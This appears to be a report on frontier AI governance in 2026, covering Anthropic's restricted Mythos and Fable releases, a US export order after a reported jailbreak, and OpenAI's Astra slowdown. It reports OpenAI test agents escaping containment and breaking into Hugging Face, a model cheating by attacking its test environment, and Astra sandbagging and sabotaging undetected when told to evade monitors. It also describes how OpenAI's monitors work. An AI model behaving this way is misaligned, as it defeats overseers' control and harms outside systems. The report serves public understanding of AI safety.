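In its 2 June post, Anthropic had said that it was hard to make safeguards both strong and precise. By 9 June it had made them strong but not precise. It accepted that its broad classifiers would catch harmless requests, and it had the weaker model answer most questions about biology and chemistry. This probably explains much of the apparent reversal within a week, though Anthropic had set no public standard that outsiders could use to judge whether the safeguards were ready.

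The public got the model's abilities outside cybersecurity after nine weeks, but Anthropic continued to restrict the cyber abilities that had worried it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) emphasised that the public could not use Fable 5 for cybersecurity tasks. Only Anthropic's partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cybersecurity blocks. A government order interrupted access to both models later in June. In October, Anthropic opened a larger programme with three levels of access, for which security professionals had to apply.

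### Safety, publicity and computing capacity

Limited access also suited Anthropic because it was short of computing capacity. Lee (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that sceptics wondered whether the company could have handled the demand. Their suspicion grew as Anthropic's services became unreliable and outside tests suggested that the model was less exceptional than advertised. Anthropic replied that safety was its only motive.

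Anthropic really was short of capacity. When it released Fable 5, which cost less than half as much per token as Mythos Preview, it included the model in subscriptions for only two weeks. After that, subscribers would have to pay extra to use it until Anthropic had enough capacity to include it again.

Yet the June release also weakens the sceptics' argument, because it shows that Anthropic could sell a model in high demand by rationing it. Anthropic could have done the same in April with high prices and limits on use. A shortage alone would not have required it to choose partners based on how important their software was, or to restrict them to security work.

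The two motives are compatible, and outsiders cannot tell how much each counted. If Anthropic could have served few extra customers in April, it gave up less revenue by turning them away, so its decision is weaker evidence that other developers would do the same. A company with spare capacity might find the choice much harder.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and said it was untrue that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's analysis three days later partly supports him. Epoch found no clear evidence of a large advance in finding flaws, since the sharp rise in discoveries could have come from the sharp rise in spending. But it found strong evidence of an advance in exploiting them, which matters more for the decision to withhold the model. On the day of the announcement,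 Willison had written in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that he thought the restriction was justified.

### How much software the defenders repaired

The best results came from companies that repaired their own products. In an update on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners and its own staff had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws and considered 400 of them serious. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws publicly recorded by 21 large organisations was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May.

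Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, did much worse. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects itself. By 22 May, outside firms and its own staff had checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated serious, and 91 percent were real. But someone had to confirm each flaw, write a report and design a repair. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to repair, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

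| Date in 2026 | What the source counted | Total | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | Serious open-source flaws reported to maintainers (Anthropic) | 530 | 75 |
| 22 May | All open-source flaws reported to maintainers (Coopersmith) | 1,596 | 97 |
| 2 November | All findings in Anthropic's public ledger (VulnCheck) | 37,966 | 217 |
| 30 November | Flaws identified in 680 open-source projects (EconoTimes) | 5,087 | 629 |

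The November totals include work done long after the nine weeks had ended. The security company VulnCheck drew the harshest conclusion from them, calculating in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but recorded only 15 more repairs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, replied that the public ledger covers only open-source software, so repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly make to their own products don't appear in it. The ledger's total also probably includes many findings that nobody has yet checked or reported, which makes the share repaired look smaller than it is. By the figures in the last row, maintainers had repaired about 12 percent.

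Some of this work did not need an unreleased model. Businesses used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to repair more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks, many more than open-source maintainers had repaired with the help of Mythos Preview by then. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked tool for transferring data, found one minor flaw and four false alarms in the results they received from Mythos Preview. Their lead developer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.

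The head start was also short compared with the time repairs take. By convention, researchers give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and users then need time to install the repair. Fable 5 came out 63 days after the announcement, so even flaws reported on the first day were still within the 90 days. Defenders kept some of their advantage because Anthropic blocked hacking in the public version. Without those blocks, attackers could have used the model to search for thousands of flaws that Anthropic had found but nobody had yet repaired.

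## A government orders models withdrawn: the United States, June 2026

Claude Fable 5 had been open to the public for three days when the US government made Anthropic withdraw it. On Friday, 12 June 2026, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department, which regulates American exports. The letter barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, a less restricted version of Fable 5 for selected partners. By the end of that night, no customer could use either model.

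In April, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because it thought a general release too dangerous. In June the government made that judgement, and Anthropic disagreed. Three days later, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the United States had never before enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model.

### How access ended and who lost it

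ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported the company's confirmation shortly after midnight, less than seven hours after the letter arrived. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its customers by nationality, so it cut off all of them. It described this as recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

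The loss also affected people who had never opened an Anthropic product, because many businesses build a model into their own sales tools or programming software, which then sends requests to Anthropic automatically. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised these businesses to trace every such connection, because a foreign employee might be using a restricted model without knowing it. The American organisations that had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software lost access too.

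The withdrawal was technically easy. Customers use these models over the internet and never hold the weights, so Anthropic only had to stop answering requests. Its older models stayed available, including Claude Opus 4.8, which many customers could switch to. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had listed replacing a released model with a weaker one as a last resort. The June withdrawal showed that a company can do roughly this in an evening, but only if the model's weights aren't available for anyone to download.

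The order was narrower than a pause. Anthropic could still train models, and its American staff could keep working with the two models it covered. But Rozenshtein pointed out that a ban on foreign employees might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

### What the government thought it had found

The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, and the two sides described that jailbreak very differently.

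Rozenshtein summarises the government's version of events, as given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. In his account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown that it could get past Fable 5's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and presented the export order as a reluctant last resort.

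Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic did not mention in its statement that officials had first asked it to fix the problem.

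The two accounts may partly concern different abilities. Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 was about finding flaws, whereas the clear advance Epoch AI had seen in Mythos Preview was in exploiting them. If the jailbreak let users write working exploits, GPT-5.5's ability to find the same flaws would do little to resolve the dispute. "Cyber weapon" was a considerable exaggeration if the jailbreak only helped users find and repair flaws. Neither side has published enough for an outsider to tell which the jailbreak did.

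The think tank CEPA writes that the US and British governments both reviewed Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic says that it, the two governments and private testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards. CEPA also calls the model "cleared by the government", which is probably too strong, because the US government had no procedure in June for clearing a model.

Anthropic's best argument was that if one narrow jailbreak is enough for a recall, hardly any developer could release a new model. It had never claimed that Fable 5 would resist every jailbreak. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex despite known universal jailbreaks supports Anthropic's argument. A government could reasonably hold a more capable model to a stricter standard, but it would then need to specify how much stricter.

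### An export licence for a conversation

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that immediately requires one company to get a licence for a particular kind of export. Such letters avoid the usual rulemaking process, in which an agency publishes a draft and takes comments. The department had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June.

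Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the published text and found that the order fit the law poorly. One provision the department cited concerns military-intelligence uses by listed countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the order covered citizens of every foreign country, unless they lived lawfully in the United States, and did not specify which military-intelligence use it was meant to prevent. Another provision, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, fits the subject better.

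Both provisions raise the question of whether using a model is an export. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released". Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or the code. The department has previously said that potential access to a technology is not a release, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

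The government would probably reply that access gives away some of the technology if foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. But the same rules exempt the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can, with much effort, work back from it to the original code. The *Harvard Law Review* essay doubts that a model deserves stricter treatment, and notes a possible exemption for software that is already widely disseminated.

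Rozenshtein was more generous and called the legal framework plausible on its face, but he was writing before the letter became public. He also thought it far from clear that using a model remotely was an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members did not think existing law covered it.

On 23 June a company called Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, so it is uncertain whether a court would have upheld them, and a later administration could try the same kind of controls again.

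### What Anthropic agreed to

Access came back in two steps, starting with Mythos 5, the more powerful version. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that its work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that the company could give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to a Bloomberg report in Fortune (2026). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* reported that about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure regained access.

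Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the letter. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a fragile truce.

The published conditions give little detail. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, address them and cooperate with the government, according to the broadcaster DW, which cited a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic also added safeguards against the reported weakness, though it had already been monitoring for jailbreaks since the launch. Nobody has published a test that Fable 5 failed on 12 June and passed on 30 June, so outsiders cannot tell how much safer the model was when it returned.

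### An unfinished threshold

The government was still designing a trigger when it ordered the models withdrawn. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, directed several agencies to develop a classified way of measuring what AI models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency would then set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

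Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers of such models. A developer could ask the government whether a model under development qualified, give officials access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner received it, and work with officials to choose those partners. The 30 days therefore come before the first limited release, which may be well before the public release.

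The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to set the threshold. On 12 June that deadline was still seven weeks away, and the government has not said that it applied a draft. Officials reportedly issued the Fable order because safeguards appeared to fail in a model that everyone already considered very capable, which does not resemble a capability trigger. They must have assumed some level of ability above which a jailbreak matters, but they did not state it.

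OpenAI felt the effects two weeks later. It had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June and had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities. At the government's request, it began with a small group of partners instead and told officials who the partners were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" when he announced it. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE, the company said it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

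No one has reported that Commerce sent OpenAI an export order, and OpenAI presented the limit as its own decision to cooperate. The limit was less disruptive than the Fable order because no customer yet depended on GPT-5.6. It also applied to everyone outside the chosen group, regardless of nationality.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

The section on frontier models in the president's executive order ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Conner (2026) nevertheless calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare.

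In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the government's steps together created a licensing system, and that companies could see how they fitted together. The government offered a voluntary review, shut down the leading models of a company that had reportedly refused a request, and then asked that company's main competitor, OpenAI, to limit a release. OpenAI agreed and waited for approval before going further. Conner argues that a program is voluntary "in name only" when the administration punishes companies that do not comply.

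The Center for American Progress is liberal and sharply critical of Trump, but the argument has support elsewhere. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) recalls a warning from when Trump signed the order that it would really set up involuntary approval, and says the Fable and GPT-5.6 episodes confirmed the warning.

The Fable order did not legally contradict the disclaimer, because the disclaimer limits only its own section of the executive order and Commerce acted under a separate export law. Conner still sees a stark contradiction, and the export law did impose a literal licence requirement, since Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national could use the two models. Just Security, a law and policy forum, had argued that a general permit system would need a statutory basis and that courts would quickly block one without it. The export letter avoided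 that obstacle for one company, at least until a court ruled on it.

The evidence for a system is still limited to one order and one request, made within two weeks of each other. OpenAI might have accepted a short delay without any threat, since it already worked closely with the government. Calling the arrangement "licensing" also makes it sound better than it was, because companies in June had to obtain permission without being able to read the criteria, submit evidence or appeal against a refusal, as applicants can in ordinary licensing.

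The government finished the framework on time and kept it secret. On 4 August, White House staff went through it with invited companies, while uninvited companies "remain in the dark", according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios could not establish who would count as a trusted partner or whether a foreign government could be one.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued for it, as Allen (2026) describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. It cited exemptions for classified information, material protected by other laws, and internal deliberations. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026)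 reports that the withheld records include a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.

Some secrecy is defensible. If the government published its cyber test, attackers would learn which abilities it fears, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. These risks are a reason to hide the test questions and perhaps the exact threshold, but a much weaker reason to hide who decides, how long a review takes, or how a company can challenge the result.

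### Force without a trigger

The June order forced a developer to immediately withdraw a released model that was earning it money, which no company's safety framework had done. Anthropic's policy would not have required the withdrawal because it had no threshold for cyber operations. Officials, unlike a developer, lose no revenue by declaring a model dangerous.

Officials may have other interests. The Pentagon had broken with Anthropic earlier in the year, and the two were still in court over its attempt to label the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export order as proof that the break had been right. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. None of this proves that the order was a punishment, and the report of a jailbreak seems to have come from a company that had invested heavily in Anthropic. But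 without a stated threshold, neither side could show whether officials had treated Anthropic differently from its rivals.

A developer can also prepare for a written trigger, as Anthropic did with ASL-3, but no company could have prepared that way for the June order because nobody knew what would set it off or end it. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser to the Biden administration, told Politico that the result was an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS. He blamed a failure to hire experts and prepare before the risks arrived.

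Unpredictable enforcement may discourage openness. Developers let partners and officials attack their models to learn about weaknesses early. If one partner's report can lead to a model being withdrawn by the following evening, developers have a reason to share less. Partners that compete with the developer also have an incentive to report more.

Some emergency power is justified because dangers can arise before agencies finish setting a threshold. If Sacks was right about the jailbreak, leaving Fable 5 online until August would have been reckless. But that does not explain why the emergency measure had to be so broad. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a standard process for evaluating models and of proportionate remedies. Officials might, for example, have required Anthropic to block requests about code until it had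 repaired the safeguard. This would have removed the reported danger and left most customers with a working model.

Anthropic did not object to the government having this power. Two days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory outside testing of the most capable models, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that such tests showed to be unacceptably risky, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The government used the power on 12 June without such tests or protection in place.

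### What the main AI laws can compel

Several laws written specifically for AI set out in advance what a developer must do. Most of them compel disclosure.

| Law | In force | What it can compel once a danger is found |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | The developer must follow its own published framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
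| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The developer must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and publish a safety framework |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | Similar disclosure, with a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Duties from 2 August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | The European Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
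| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025; voluntary | Signatories promise to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable by criteria they set beforehand |

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums are small for the companies concerned, since the main duties in both states fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A fine under the EU Act can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

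SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable, which was the basis of the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. But it doesn't require any particular promise, so a developer that expects to break a demanding one can avoid a fine by weakening it first.

New York nearly went further. In June 2025 its legislature passed a bill that would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, although what counted as "unreasonable" would have been open to dispute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing to amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

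Illinois has the first state law requiring independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Annual audits are too slow for a case like Fable 5, but they could show whether a company follows its framework between emergencies, which outsiders have mostly had to take on trust.

The European Commission's power comes closest to what the Commerce Department did. The Act applies its strictest duties to models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. This threshold measures computing, so it identifies models that deserve attention but doesn't show what they can do. The Commission can then test a model itself. It may demand changes if it finds a serious and substantiated concern, and it can go as far as a recall from the European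 market. Before making a demand, it may open a dialogue in which the developer offers commitments. A developer that ignores a demand risks the fine.

Capability triggers enter European law through the Code of Practice, which gives developers one way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories include Anthropic and OpenAI, but not Meta, which declined to sign. They define levels of risk for their models, largely by capability, and decide beforehand which levels are acceptable. If a model's risk is unacceptable, they must strengthen its safeguards or keep it off the market. Developers still set the levels, as they do in their own frameworks, but the Commission can question their choices.

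None of these laws would have let an official withdraw Fable 5 on 12 June. California's law would probably not even have required Anthropic to report a demonstrated jailbreak that had hurt nobody. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, and the Commission's powers began seven weeks later. Even with those powers, the Commission would have had to gather evidence and hear the company first, so it could hardly have acted in an evening, but Anthropic would have known what it was accused of. The Commission could also have removed the model only from Europe.

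## OpenAI stops and resumes work on Astra, August 2026

On 7 August 2026, eight weeks after the US government ordered Anthropic to withdraw two models, OpenAI announced that it was slowing work on its model Astra. Its tests suggested that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The framework called for OpenAI to stop work at that level, whereas officials had acted against Anthropic without a written threshold.

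### The rule for the Critical level

Under the April 2025 version of the framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them, at every level of severity, without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI feared that one person with such a model could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own.

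OpenAI listed the safeguards that models at the lower level, High, would need. For a Critical model, its instruction was to "halt further development" until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". The instructions for biology and automated AI research are almost identical.

No such standard existed. An appendix to the framework gives examples of safeguards and lists security practices, but only for High models. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, and it had almost sixteen months to do so. But when OpenAI declared Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September 2026, it still linked to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that introduced the April 2025 version.

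Anthropic had been in much the same position with ASL-4, which it never fully defined, but it withdrew its promise to pause before that promise required it to stop. OpenAI's rule was still in force when the company had to apply it.

The wording left OpenAI discretion over what to halt and for how long. "Further development" could mean work on one model or on its successors too, and OpenAI did not say whether small experiments count. The halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified the safeguards, which it could do without building them. However, a separate passage requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk while a Critical model is still in development.

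OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. It appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, which advises it, and can decide without the group. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

### The Hugging Face incident and the weeks that followed

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were being tested on how well they could write exploits, and OpenAI had lowered their safeguards for the test. It had not been monitoring the model responsible. As Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

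In *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, Constantin (2026) counted at least three escapes from OpenAI's test environments within three weeks.

Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI was still repairing its research systems when several days of tests showed that Astra, its next model, was much better at hacking. On the evening of 6 August the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and said so publicly the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

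| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI stops its riskiest research work |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out the Critical level for Astra |
| 18 August | OpenAI describes the slowdown and says it will revise its framework |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large RL run that it had held back |
| 1 September | OpenAI declares Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient for release |
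| 3 September | OpenAI releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the pause possibly the first public example of a leading company slowing a model because of cyber concerns. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April for similar reasons, but had not paused development of more capable models.

### What stopped and what carried on

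OpenAI gave its fullest account on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had used different rules for different kinds of work and had not stopped everything at once.

| Work | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet | Stopped it immediately after the Hugging Face incident, then reviewed each workload before letting it resume |
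| RL training on the latest models meant for deployment | Paused it for two weeks |
| The largest planned RL run | Held it back until new safety and security requirements were in place |
| Work on Astra that fell short of the new security rules | Paused it from 7 August until it complied |
| Smaller training runs and tests | Continued them under stricter controls |
| Some small experimental training runs | Still held them back on 1 September |

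OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after saying it was on hold. That run was for future versions of Astra, so the hold delayed those versions more than Astra itself. None of OpenAI's accounts mentions a pause in pretraining.

The Critical trigger caused only some of these stops. OpenAI later explained that the two-week pause in RL followed the Hugging Face incident, and that it had stopped the workloads with possible internet access before it had any results suggesting that Astra was Critical. A company with no framework might well have done the same after its agents had broken into another company. Specifically because of the trigger, OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet the new rules, began monitoring all of Astra's work with tools, and expanded its tests of the safeguards.

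Almost everything the public knows about the slowdown comes from OpenAI. Press reports such as *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* (Gonzales, 2026) relayed the company's announcements. Outsiders could see that Astra was released on 3 September, but they couldn't see whether a particular cluster of chips had been idle in August.

### The evidence that Astra was Critical

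According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, in which a model must turn 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits. OpenAI distrusted this result because the model might have seen the flaws in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and exploited that instead.

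The company therefore assembled a new set of 20 serious flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control of the target program far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous top model, while using far less text. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws. When OpenAI's experts had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, it found new flaws in both and combined them into complete attacks.

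OpenAI declared the level reached, although it could have argued that the evidence was insufficient. The rule refers to "many" critical systems and every level of severity, while OpenAI's main published examples concern a browser and an operating system. The declaration is evidence against the worry, raised by the February releases, that a developer will always find a reason to say its model has not reached the level.

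The declaration is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because by 1 September OpenAI believed that its safeguards were ready, so calling the model Critical no longer meant stopping. OpenAI gave up more by making the statement of 7 August. It could have kept quiet until it had run more tests, but instead it announced a doubt that obliged it to slow down.

### The new safeguards

OpenAI tightened security first. Model-written code must now run in a stronger sandbox, a sealed-off environment that limits what a program can reach. The company designed its network controls so that breaching one point would not be enough to reach the internet. It encrypted the saved copies of Astra, restricted access to them, and applied its strictest rules to all work on Astra or on hacking ability.

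OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Before the incident, it had concentrated on models its staff were using and on the main RL runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. Under the new system, small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its written reasoning and the full sequence of events. The monitors look for break-ins, data theft and sabotage by the model itself, while Anthropic uses a similar system to catch malicious customers.

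OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something worrying. An alert about a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

Finally, the company changed its training to discourage deception and cheating, and introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff may use it. After a model passes, OpenAI still restricts it for an initial period before making it widely available inside the company as a coding agent. In February, OpenAI had argued that its framework did not require safeguards against misalignment for internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex. It accepted that the framework required them for Astra, because of the model's hacking skill and ability to act autonomously.

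### What the slowdown cost

OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave a figure only for monitoring. It estimated that running a model with monitoring takes roughly 20 percent more computing than running it without. The increase varies a lot from task to task.

Constantin overstated this by describing it as a fifth of the machine spent watching the machine, because the 20 percent applies only to the inference being monitored. Suppose a company uses 100 units of computing a day, of which 40 go to inference that it has to monitor. Monitoring then adds 8 units, not 20. That is still a lot of computing for a safeguard that adds nothing to what the model can do. The extra computing continued after the slowdown, because OpenAI applied similar monitoring to all customer use of Astra that involves tools.

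The time OpenAI lost is harder to estimate. It released the model 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical, but it has not said when it would have released it otherwise. Ordinary testing would have taken some of that time anyway.

OpenAI's precautions also made Astra less useful to customers. At first, OpenAI gave the model's most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. It warned that its filters and monitors would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also stop some agencies and businesses from repairing their own systems while AI was helping attackers.

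### How OpenAI judged its own safeguards

On 1 September, OpenAI published the nearest thing to the missing Critical standard. It wrote that safeguards for a model like Astra must robustly prevent attackers from using it to exploit unknown flaws in critical systems or to carry out complete attacks on hardened targets. The safeguards must also quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. In the same post, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", so outsiders saw the requirements only when they saw OpenAI's conclusion.

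The requirements contain no numbers, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. The verdict uses the same phrase as OpenAI's standard for High models, so its wording is not specific to the Critical level. When the framework came out in 2025, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that "sufficiently minimizing the risk" could describe what is needed at any level of danger.

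OpenAI published results to support its verdict. In tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers provide a further layer of protection.

In another test, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave the models exploit-writing tasks that were very hard or impossible, and left a way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own work, Astra set off about half as many alarms for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

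These are large improvements, but six days after the release OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of their limits. It explained how the cheating test related to the model's training and to the incident, and added that a model may still be unreliable in other settings even if no failures have been observed. It also cited signs that the model can tell when it is being tested.

A more serious difficulty is that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, as OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) on the day of the release. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected.

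OpenAI says Astra did these things mainly under instruction and is less inclined than its predecessor to break rules. If that is right, the monitors have less to catch. But they are there in case the alignment tests missed something, and in that case they would have to catch a model better able to hide what it was doing.

Low test scores are also less reassuring if a model can underperform without being detected. This hardly matters for hacking, where Astra had already reached the top level, but it matters more for biology, where OpenAI relied partly on Astra scoring below the cut-offs for Critical. Those cut-offs were also provisional. OpenAI introduced three new biology tests with Astra, used a survey of 14 outside experts to help set the cut-offs, and said that setting them was difficult.

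Outsiders did some of the testing. The security company Irregular assessed Astra's hacking ability, and outside testers looked for jailbreaks. OpenAI had also said on 7 August that it would work with government agencies and AI safety organisations. The outsiders' results could inform the decision, but under the framework OpenAI alone decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

### Rewriting the framework

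On 18 August OpenAI said it needed a broader approach than the existing framework, one that would cover training as well as deployment and fit the abilities of future models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) interpreted this as an admission that the framework was out of date.

OpenAI said it intended to involve external organisations, but did not name them or say whether they would review the text, advise on it or have to approve it. The existing rules give no vote to anyone outside the company: the Safety Advisory Group reviews any change and makes a recommendation, and the leadership decides.

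It was also unclear who inside OpenAI was responsible for the work. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

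The two accounts agree that senior staff in existing teams had taken responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. They differ on whether OpenAI still had a Preparedness team as well. Either way, OpenAI was reorganising this work within weeks of first having to apply its most demanding rule.

In late September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives the best idea of where the revision was heading. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. Companies in aviation and nuclear power write them. OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run, and called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

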